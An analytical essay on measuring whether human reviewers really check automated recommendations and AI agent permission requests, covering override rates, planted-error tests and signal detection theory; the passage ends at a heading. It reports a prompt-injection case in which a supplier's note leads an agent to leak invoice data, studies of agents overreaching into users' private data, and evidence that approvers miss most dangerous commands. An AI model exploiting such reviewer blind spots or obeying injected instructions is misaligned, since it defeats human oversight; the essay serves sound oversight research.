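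Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. Tired staff would dismiss useful and useless alerts alike, so similar rates would point to fatigue. At Brigham and Women's, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 97.1 percent depending on the type, which suggests that the intensive care staff did distinguish between alerts. Fatigue within a type is still possible, since staff may have learned that dose warnings are usually useless and stopped reading them, while still reading the rare warnings about older patients.

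One recommended measure for future work is a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. This measures the decision itself and accounts for systems whose alerts were poor from the start. But experts must judge responses at the start and again later using the same criteria, which takes far more work than counting clicks. The rate could also fall for other reasons, such as new staff or sicker patients, so a hospital would still need to show that too many alerts, or irrelevant ones, had caused the fall.

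### When a child-welfare tool showed the wrong score

Overrides are easier to judge when someone later discovers which recommendations were wrong. This happened in Allegheny County, where hotline staff decide whether reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

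A fault made the tool read some facts about families as zero, so it displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with staff decisions up to December 2017. The paper excluded cases that the law required the county to investigate and those already under investigation.

Of the cases labelled mandatory, staff sent 66 percent for investigation and overrode the label in the other 34 percent. When the label was wrong, they overrode it 43 percent of the time. The difference in override rates between wrong and correct labels is somewhat larger than nine points, because the 34 percent includes the wrongly labelled cases. If a quarter of the labels had been wrong, for example, staff would have overridden 31 percent of the correct ones.

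Staff also compensated for scores that were too low. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent otherwise. Outcomes support these decisions, as social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose correct score was higher, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families. When scores were too high, staff made a clear correction only in the highest-risk group.

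De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can protect against a faulty algorithm, but staff could have produced these results without noticing any fault. They still had the caller's account and the county's records. If the tool missed a family's three earlier investigations, a worker could see them in the records and order a new investigation, whatever she thought of the score. The study is good evidence that staff kept using their own information, but weaker evidence that they could tell when the tool had failed. This distinction may not matter for the child's safety, but it matters to anyone who expects overrides to reveal a software fault. Staff overrode wrong labels more often for over a year, and the fault still went unnoticed for some time.

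"Wrong" here also means different from the score the model should have displayed. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, so a worker who overrides it may be right.

Two of the results are hard to reconcile. Staff investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label before the tool was introduced, and 71 percent of those that qualified afterwards, which suggests that the tool influenced them. But among the later cases that should have had the label, the share investigated was about the same whatever score the tool displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed label had caused the rise, the share for cases without it should have stayed closer to 58 percent. Perhaps the tool made staff more alert to such families whatever the score, or there were too few cases with much lower scores to show a difference.

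Conditions in Allegheny County were favourable because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, the staff had learned to make these decisions before there was a score and could inspect the original data. New employees who had always worked with the tool might rely on it more. Needing a supervisor's approval probably lowered the override rate, so the 34 percent figure depends on this procedure as much as on the staff.

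Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues describes a similar test in Maryland courts, where people had made errors in working out recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly severe. Whether people correct an error can thus depend on its direction, and a single override rate for all errors would not show this.

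Override rates in public services can also be close to zero. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the group, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, reported that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Nobody knows how many of the system's assignments were wrong, so the low rate doesn't show that the clerks were less careful than the staff in Allegheny County.

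### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known figure for hasty approval comes from the health insurer Cigna. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx system flagged claims in which the test or procedure did not match an accepted diagnosis. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

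ProPublica attributes the average of 1.2 seconds per claim to internal company documents but does not explain how Cigna calculated it. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims, which would take a minute at the average rate. The average might be higher because other doctors were slower, batches were smaller or it included time spent waiting for the computer.

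Because doctors handled the claims in batches, 1.2 seconds is an average and may not be the time spent on any single claim. A doctor could spend a minute reading down a list of 50 names and procedures, or spend 50 seconds on one odd case and click through the rest in 10 seconds, and the average would be the same. The size of each batch, the time spent on it and whether the doctor opened any file would be more informative.

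The monthly totals are stronger evidence than the average because they don't depend on how anyone measured time. In Cigna's records, one doctor had 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked eight hours on each of about forty working days and done nothing else, she could have spent an average of at most about 9.5 seconds on each claim. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Two colleagues had more than 80,000 and 63,000 denials in the same period. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the figures represented denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

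Nobody outside Cigna knows the override rate, meaning how often a doctor looked at a proposed denial and refused to sign it. Appeals are not a good basis for estimating it, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal. One patient who did, a physician, lost his first appeal over a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary.

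Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, disputed that doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended this as a cheap way to refuse payments that Cigna was entitled to refuse. If he is right, the list alone determined which claims were refused, and timing the doctors measures only how long they took to sign.

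Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed some of the claims in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The remaining claims allege unfair competition and a breach of Cigna's duty to act in its members' interests, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The court was deciding whether the allegations could support a lawsuit if they were true, so its ruling does not confirm the 1.2-second figure. In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) even denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

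The lawsuit may produce better data. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties agreed to question Cigna's witnesses jointly with the lawyers in a second PxDx class action, in Connecticut. The court had set the California trial for 30 November 2027.

### Twenty seconds per target

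The figure of 20 seconds for the Israeli army's use of Lavender comes from one intelligence officer's account rather than from records. In April 2024, the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and possible targets for bombing. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. According to the report, the check often consisted of making sure that the target was a man.

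The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the conditions set by international law and the army's own rules.

Cigna's average reportedly comes from company documents, but the 20-second figure is an officer's recollection of his own work. He may have remembered a typical case, a fast one or the pace during the busiest weeks. It is also unclear whether the 20 seconds covered the whole decision or only one step, with other officers checking the target before or after him. His account is still important evidence, because he was there and admitted to something that reflects badly on himself. In its reply, the army described what analysts were required to do but gave no times. Both statements could be true if officers had to make an independent check and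 some did it in 20 seconds. Time-stamped records of the approvals could show how common that was, but none are public.

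## Tests with planted errors

Two invented reviewers, Nora and Tim, each decide on the same 1,000 requests from a coding agent. Ten of the requests would do harm if approved. Each reviewer rejects 30 requests, so both have an override rate of 3 percent, but they reject very different ones.

| | Nora | Tim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 21 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
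| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The *catch rate* is the share of harmful or wrong proposals that a reviewer rejects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of harmless proposals they reject. An analyst can't calculate either from an ordinary log, because the log doesn't show which requests were harmful. Auditing a random sample of approvals can miss all the harmful ones. Tim approved 970 requests, nine of them harmful. An expert who checked 100 of those approvals at random would find no harmful ones more than a third of the time.

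*Planted errors* avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answers in advance and decides how many errors to insert. They could also show whether reviewers approved more of the agents' code because it had improved or because they were reading it less carefully, which Yu and colleagues could not determine from pull requests.

### Telling good from bad, and readiness to reject

A high catch rate doesn't prove good review either, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

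Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, separates the ability to tell good from bad from the readiness to reject. It assumes that each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which can be weak or strong. Harmful requests give stronger impressions on average, but some harmless ones look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. The reviewer rejects every request whose impression exceeds a personal threshold. If the impressions from both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

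d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 97.5 percent becomes 1.96. Nora's d′ is 3.3 and Tim's is 0.6. Someone who rejected half of all requests by tossing a coin would catch five of the ten harmful ones, far more than Tim, but would have a d′ of 0. The threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, is

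c = −½ × [ z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate) ]

A lower c means the reviewer rejects more readily. Neither formula works if a rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent, which is common in small tests. The usual fix is to add half a rejection and half an approval to each group before calculating the rates.

Response latency can't replace these measures. Suppose two reviewers each take three seconds to approve a command that empties a database. One recognised the name of the test copy, which the team empties every day, and the other didn't read the command. Their log entries are identical, but if the command had named the live database, the first reviewer would have stopped and the second would have approved it just as fast. When responses are fast, a high catch rate suggests skill and a low one suggests inattention.

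### One dangerous command per session

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor took part in coding sessions. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behaviour was being studied.

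Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command (95 percent Wilson interval, 11.6 to 15.8 percent). Each tester saw one planted error, so the interval needs no correction for repeated decisions by the same person. It accounts for chance in who took part, but not for the researchers' choice of commands, which can affect the rate a great deal. In scalex.dev's game, players missed 11.7 percent of obviously destructive commands and 35 percent of those that accessed credentials or other things outside the task. They missed 64.7 percent of the time on the hardest, a familiar-looking script command whose malicious contents appeared in the history just above the prompt.

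The announcement gives no false rejection rate for the testers. If they rejected harmless prompts about as often as Claude Code's users reject prompts in real work (3 percent of the time), their d′ was about 0.8, only slightly better than Tim's.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic interprets this as people doing worse as sessions get longer. That may be right, but the drop could also come from how the researchers chose the position of the planted prompt, which isn't described in the announcement. Suppose they always placed it halfway through a session of fixed duration. Testers who clicked through without reading would have seen more prompts by then, so they would be more likely to be in the group past 50. That group's catch rate would be low even if nobody's attention had declined. The number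 of testers in each group isn't in the announcement either. If there were 100 in the late group, the confidence interval around 5 percent would run from 2 to 11 percent.

The browser game's developer grouped plays by the number of commands completed, which separates fast players from slow ones, and excluded players who blocked everything. In every group, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end. This is some evidence that the decline is real, although the developer points out that players may also have rushed as time ran out.

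Some testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because the test environment was disposable and they had no code or customers of their own to lose. That would lower the catch rate, but other features of the experiment could have raised it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command had replaced a prompt that belonged to the task, so it may have looked out of place. A real error usually arises from the work and has a plausible reason behind it. The testers' knowledge of code also matters. The announcement calls them professional testers, while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers".

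Each person saw only one planted error, so the result could mean that 14 percent of testers read every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone reads occasionally and has a 14 percent chance of catching any given error. A second planted error would help to tell these apart. In the first case, nearly everyone who caught one error would catch the other, while in the second, only about 14 percent of them would. If some people read reliably, an employer could give them the risky requests, but if everyone reads one prompt in seven, reassigning the work would achieve little.

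Anthropic also ran its automatic classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. This comparison also lacks false rejection rates, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic designed the study itself, so an independent repetition would be valuable, ideally with the commands and the rule for placing them made public.

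### Four approval screens

People can also miss an error because the screen doesn't show it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

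The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers act as reviewers, 20 for each of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them on malicious requests, for a total of 960. The screens ranged from a short description of the action to a version that traced the file back to its sources and stated the combined effect in one sentence above the buttons.

| What the screen showed | Accuracy | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median time | Brier score |
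|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 68.3% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Exact details of the action | 73.3% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full history | 77.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
| The same facts, linked and summarised | 80.8% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

The catch rate rose by 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last. Part of that came from a greater readiness to reject, since the volunteers also turned down more harmless requests. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of that part. In the pooled data, d′, which measures how well volunteers told malicious requests from harmless ones, was about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the linked summary. If volunteers with the short description had only become as ready to reject as those with the summary, they would have caught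 about 57 percent. So about 12 of the 31 points reflect a greater readiness to reject, and the other 19 reflect a better ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

The low catch rate with the short description is not good evidence that volunteers were inattentive. In two-thirds of the malicious requests, as with the invoice file, the problem was in the earlier steps. Volunteers who saw neither the history nor the user's limits could only guess about these requests, however carefully they read.

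The decision times show both meanings of a fast response. People made the quickest and least accurate decisions when there was little on the screen to read. But people with the linked summary decided about five seconds faster than people who had the same facts in a chronological list, and were slightly more accurate. A manager could not have predicted from the times alone which screen led to the best decisions.

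The benefit of linking the facts is less certain than the benefit of showing them. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, volunteers with the linked summary approved 7.9 percentage points fewer malicious requests than those with the list. The 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so there may be no benefit. Each of these two groups approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps.

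The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matches their results. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Hossain and colleagues describe confidence as better calibrated with the linked summary, but the score also improves when people are right more often. With the short description, someone who was right 68.3 percent of the time and always stated that confidence would score 0.217, slightly worse than the actual 0.210. The same calculation for the linked summary gives 0.155, and the actual score was 0.143. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from better decisions. On every screen, the volunteers' confidence contained little information about which of their decisions were correct.

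### Actions that nobody requested

The people in these tests judged dangerous or forbidden actions. Agents also take actions that merely go beyond what the user requested, and the right answer is less clear for those. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

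One group of 34 approved or denied every action. For a group of 44, a model's decisions, fixed in advance, allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the person. A group of 35 first set rules for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

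| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, with an interval from 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule writers later, without random assignment. Among people assigned at random, the gap between the rule writers and those who approved each action was larger, at 25 points.

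Most of the overreach went ahead because people approved it when asked, not because their rules gave broad permission. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. When asked about overreach, the rule-writers approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the group that was asked about every action. These percentages aren't fully comparable, because rule-writers who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it. But the total share of overreach blocked includes those automatic refusals, and it was still lowest for the rule-writers. The study can't show why they approved so much, since the three designs differed in several ways at once.

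Slower decisions didn't protect them. The rule-writers spent an average of 9.0 seconds on each request, while those who approved everything spent 7.9. (The second average includes trivial requests, such as searching an inbox, which the rule-writers never saw.)

Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between the groups. Their earlier preferences were also a poor guide to what they did. Before the simulated day, the rule-writers had said which kinds of action the assistant should never take on its own initiative. They then received 56 requests for overreach of those kinds and approved 24. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details.

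The results also depend on what counts as an error. In the group that approved every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had requested the call. Most of them probably found it helpful. Excluding that action raises the group's share of blocked overreach from 60 to 68 percent. Yan separates what the task required from what the person wanted, and anyone who plants errors at work has to do the same. A proposal shouldn't be in the test if colleagues with plenty of time can't agree that it's wrong.

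### Planting errors in live work

A test in live work uses real operators and real screens, but the planted action could actually run. The test that Hsu and colleagues propose requires blocking it reliably, which takes two independent protections. The service that carries out approved actions should refuse anything with a planted identifier, and the action should be harmless even if that check fails, for example because the database it names is an empty decoy. A trial run in which someone deliberately approves the planted action will show whether the block works.

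Replacing the text of a real prompt, as Anthropic did, is simpler than sending a separate request, but it can disrupt live work. If the operator rejects the dangerous text, the agent receives a rejection of its original, harmless command and may change its plan. A separate request avoids this if the agent never receives the answer. The log should mark planted requests so that analysts can exclude them from ordinary rates. If Nora rejected nine planted errors on top of the 30 requests she usually rejects, her override rate would rise from 3 to almost 4 percent even though the agent had not changed.

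The operator should learn about the test as soon as she has decided. Otherwise she might spend an hour investigating an attack that never happened, or call in the security team.

#### Which errors to plant

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests testing operators with invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses. The tester knows the right answer to an invented case from the start, but for a replay someone has to establish it by examining the case with enough time and resources. The organisation can then compare that answer with what operators catch under their normal workload.

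Replays are usually more realistic, because the error arose from real work. A test with only obviously dangerous commands would overstate how well people catch errors, as the differences between threats in scalex.dev's game suggest. It is better to include several kinds of error and report a catch rate for each. The tester also needs to check that an attentive person could find each error using the screen and the available files. If not, a miss shows a fault in the screen and can't be used to judge the operator.

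Each planted error should have a harmless counterpart that looks similar, such as the same deletion command aimed at a temporary folder. The counterparts give a false rejection rate and show whether operators are reading or just reacting to alarming words. In the game, players blocked 45 percent of requests to delete a folder of build output, a routine step before rebuilding a program.

#### How many, and how often

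Ten planted errors are enough to show that Nora and Tim have different catch rates if she catches nine and he catches one. The Wilson interval for her rate runs from 60 to 98 percent, and his runs from 2 to 40 percent. Ten are too few to distinguish Nora from a colleague who catches seven, whose interval runs from 40 to 89 percent. If decisions are independent, an analyst needs about 80 planted errors before a change and 80 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a team's catch rate has fallen from 80 to 60 percent. If each operator sees ten planted errors and decisions by the same operator have a correlation of 0.1, the analyst needs about 150 in each period.

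One way to reduce the number is to put several errors into the same piece of work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials that did this with scientific papers. In one, 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and in another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. This method gives each person a score from a single paper. It suits reviews of long code changes better than reviews of single commands. A reviewer who has found one serious error may look harder for others, or may reject the work and stop reading.

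An operator who handles 1,000 requests a month, with one planted error in every hundred, needs eight months to see 80 of them. Planting five in every hundred would be faster but would make errors much more common than in normal work. Planted errors also use up some of the attention that the test is meant to measure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each additional approval request draws on the same limited attention, so a system that asks a person about five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that asks about five. Most teams should therefore plant few errors, combine the results of several operators and accept that they will learn more about the team than about any individual.

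The timing should be random so that operators can't predict the test. To find out whether attention declines over a long session, the tester should give each operator planted errors both early and late in the session and compare that operator's results at the two points. Random positions alone aren't enough, because operators who stop after 20 requests will never see an error placed at the sixtieth. Yu and colleagues recommend a second inspection after long runs of approvals. Such runs are natural when most requests are harmless, so they don't indicate a problem by themselves, but they are a sensible place for some of the planted errors.

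#### What to tell the people being tested

A reasonable approach is to tell operators that tests will take place and what the organisation will do with the results, but keep the timing and content secret. Complete secrecy would probably give the most natural behaviour at first, but it is hard to justify at work and can't last, because operators will talk about the first planted error they discover. Operators also need to know that they won't be punished for missing an error. Otherwise, they may protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual, which would raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate.

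Immediate feedback on planted errors also trains operators. This is good for safety, but it makes the results harder to interpret, since by the tenth planted error an operator has already had feedback on nine. An analyst who wants to know how people performed before the programme can use only each person's response to their first planted error.

### Whether rare planted errors predict rare real ones

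Tests with many wrong proposals are efficient, but live work contains few. The four tests differ widely in this respect.

| Test | Wrong proposals | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 66% | 43% to 59% for three harmless commands that players often blocked |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 39% | 60% | 6% |
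| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked summary | 50% | 76% | 14% |

The test with the rarest errors had the lowest catch rate. The tests also differ in their participants, their errors and what people knew beforehand, so the table can't show how much of the difference in catch rates is due to rarity. For instance, players of the browser game knew they were looking for threats.

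Under signal detection theory, the rarity of malicious requests should matter even if people stay equally attentive. When half of all requests are malicious, a false rejection rate of 14 percent is tolerable. In live work, it would mean turning down about 140 harmless requests in every thousand, and no operator would keep that up for long. If the volunteers with the linked summary raised their threshold until they rejected only 3 percent of harmless requests, their catch rate would fall from 76 to about 46 percent with no loss of ability. For those with the short description, it would fall from 45 to about 27 percent. If attention also weakened, these rates would fall further. Hossain and colleagues warn that professionals who seldom meet a violation may behave differently, and call for studies that vary how common violations are.

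Planting errors in live work gets closer to real conditions, but it makes errors more common than they would otherwise be. Suppose one real request in a thousand is harmful and the organisation plants ten more. Operators now see eleven harmful requests per thousand instead of one. If the planted errors are indistinguishable from real ones, the catch rate is a fair estimate of how well operators perform while the programme runs. It probably overstates how well they performed before the programme and how well they would perform if it ended.

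An organisation can measure this effect by planting errors at different rates in comparable teams. If operators catch 70 percent of planted errors when these make up 5 in 100 requests, but 50 percent when they make up 1 in 200, they probably catch an even smaller share at the natural rate. If the two results are about the same, the estimate is easier to trust.

Realism is harder to check, because planted errors cover only the failures that someone thought of. Reid and colleagues say that such tests reveal which known types of failure operators miss. Real incidents provide some evidence about the other types. When a harmful action comes to light, the organisation can check whether an operator approved it and whether the planted set contained anything similar. It also needs to examine rejected requests in the same way, because incidents alone would leave out every real error that an operator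 caught. Gathering enough cases for a reliable comparison may take years, but even a few could show that the planted errors are the wrong kind.

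## Operators' own accounts compared with records

Planted errors test what operators catch, but not whether they can accurately estimate how fast they respond or how often they override the system. An organisation that sends out a questionnaire because it has no usable log needs to know how far it can trust the answers. To find out, someone has to ask operators for estimates and compare them with a log of the same decisions.

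### How to compare an estimate with a log

Suppose an operator answered 200 permission requests last week and rejected six. On Friday, a researcher asks her how many she rejected and how long she usually took to answer, writes down her answers, and only then opens the log. The operator would probably repeat the log if she had seen it first, and she might have started counting if she had known on Monday what the questions would be. The researcher can get her consent in advance without saying which week the questions will cover.

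The estimate and the log must cover the same person, the same period and the same quantity. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because "How long do you usually take?" has more than one right answer. In the earlier log of ten requests, the eight answered ones had a median of 9 seconds and a mean of 86. An operator's estimate of "about ten seconds" would be close to the median, but the mean is almost nine times as long. Asking how many of every ten requests she answered within ten seconds is clearer. The question should also define when the response time starts. Someone who returned from a forty-minute lunch to a waiting command and read it for forty seconds may well think of that as a forty-second response.

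A question about overrides has to specify which requests to count. If the operator has ticked "always allow" for tests, she may or may not count those commands among her approvals, so the researcher should ask only about requests she answered herself. The logged rate for the week needs no confidence interval here, because she rejected exactly 3 percent of the requests. The uncertainty discussed earlier arises only when someone uses that week to predict other weeks.

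#### Correlation and agreement

Researchers often summarise such comparisons with a correlation, which measures whether people who give higher estimates also have higher logged values, not whether the estimates are accurate. If three operators estimate their response times at 1, 2 and 3 minutes and the logged times are 10, 20 and 30 minutes, the correlation is 1, although every estimate is a tenth of the logged time. The correlation can also be zero when the estimates are close. If the logged times are 9, 10 and 11 seconds and the operators estimate 10, 9 and 10 seconds, the correlation is zero, although each estimate is off by only one second.

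A *ratio error* is the estimate divided by the logged value. In the tenfold example, all three ratios are 0.1. Real errors would vary from person to person, as in this invented group:

| Operator | Estimated median | Logged median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 s | 20 s | 0.25 |
| B | 10 s | 20 s | 0.5 |
| C | 20 s | 20 s | 1 |
| D | 30 s | 15 s | 2 |
| E | 40 s | 10 s | 4 |

Guessing half the true time and guessing double are errors of the same size in opposite directions, so they should cancel out. They do if the analyst averages the logarithms of the ratios and converts the result back, which gives a typical ratio of exactly 1. The ordinary average of the ratios is 1.55, which would suggest that the group overestimates by about half.

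An average ratio of 1 doesn't make the individual estimates useful, since only one of the five is right. The *limits of agreement*, which Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised in medicine in the 1980s, describe the spread. They are the range that should contain about 95 percent of individual errors. For ratios, with m and s as the mean and standard deviation of their natural logarithms, they are

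limits = exp( m ± 1.96 × s )

Here m is 0 and s is 1.10, so the limits run from 0.12 to 8.6. One person's estimate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the logged time to more than eight times as long. Five operators are too few to determine these limits well, because each limit is uncertain by a factor of more than five. With 100 operators and the same spread, that factor would fall to about 1.5.

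Ratios don't work for an operator who rejected nothing, because the logged value is zero, so override rates also need plain differences. If an operator thinks she rejected 20 of 200 requests and the log has six, her estimate is 14 rejections, or seven percentage points, too high. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people rely on AI advice, asked participants how many answers they had got right and subtracted the actual number, once keeping the sign and once ignoring it. Both versions are necessary. If one operator guesses ten rejections too many and another guesses ten too few, the average signed error is zero and the average absolute error is ten.

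### Nurses and prescribers

No published study appears to compare operators' estimates of their own response times or override rates with logs of the same decisions. Some hospital studies come close, covering response times and overrides, but they don't match each person's estimates to that person's records. Studies of programmers do match each person's reports to their records, but for other quantities, such as confidence. Research on how people estimate time saved at work or time spent on a phone is less relevant.

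*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) compared nurses' answers with video in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, where each infant has a private room. Of the unit's 62 nurses, 56 filled in a questionnaire, and 23 percent of them said they respond to a critical alarm by going to the room immediately. Cameras then recorded 5,451 critical alarms from ten infants. Of the alarms that sounded when no nurse was in the room, 26 percent brought a nurse in within 90 seconds.

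The two percentages are close, but the first is a share of nurses and the second is a share of alarms. The 26 percent could come from a quarter of the nurses going to every alarm, or from all of them going to every fourth one. "Immediately" may also mean much less than 90 seconds. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, nobody can check whether the nurses who said they go at once were the ones who did. A code number on each form would have allowed that check without revealing names to colleagues, if the video also identified who entered.

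Joshi and colleagues report a median response time of 55 seconds, but this covers only responses within 90 seconds. Since nearly three-quarters of the alarms had no response in that time, the median for all alarms must be longer than 90 seconds. A nurse who estimated her usual response at two minutes could therefore be right, even though her estimate might look too pessimistic compared with the reported median.

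The questionnaire and the video do agree that nurses are selective about which alarms they respond to. Nurses said they look at their handheld device first and use what they know about the infant to decide whether to go. On video, they were more likely to respond to some types of alarm than others, and to longer alarms than shorter ones. Many alarms stopped within ten seconds, so staying away was often reasonable. This suggests that people can describe how they choose what to respond to, but it doesn't show whether they know how often or how fast they respond.

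In another survey, *Perspectives of staff nurses*, nurses in four American hospitals did estimate how long it took to answer a patient's call light. Their average estimates ranged from 3.42 to 3.70 minutes, depending on the shift. The survey includes no log to check these estimates against. *The contribution of staff call light response time* describes the kind of log that hospitals keep. The log measures the time from when a patient presses the button until someone cancels the call in the room, averaged for each ward and month.

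An average response time across nurses can't show whether an individual nurse misjudged her own speed. If she estimated three and a half minutes and the logged average was six, her colleagues might have been slower, or nurses might have reached the room in three and a half minutes but cancelled the call only after helping the patient.

Research on overrides has a similar gap. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), two pharmacy students watched 18 health professionals on three heart wards in London and noted what prescribers did with each alert. The researchers then interviewed 16 people about the alerts and asked those who had received alerts why they had acted as they did. They didn't ask anyone to estimate how often they overrode alerts. Asking this before the interviews would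 have let the researchers compare the estimates with the students' records.

Their results show what that question would need to specify. Prescribers overrode 80 percent of alerts during ward rounds and 51 percent at other times. A doctor who was thinking of the morning round could say "about eight in ten", and one who was thinking of the afternoon could say "about half", and both could be right. (The abstract gives an overall rate of 69 percent of 199 alerts, but the table in the paper contains 77 overrides among 119 alerts, which is 65 percent.)

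The rule for counting alerts would also affect the comparison. A reminder to assess the risk of blood clots appeared for every medicine a doctor prescribed until someone completed the assessment, but the observers recorded repeated alerts only once per encounter with a patient. A doctor who dismissed the reminder for ten medicines in one encounter would remember ten overrides, while the record would contain one.

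The interviews were useful for learning why prescribers dismissed the reminder, which a log of clicks would not have shown. Several explained that they dismissed it during the morning round because the clot assessment was a job for the afternoon.

### What developers say about permission requests

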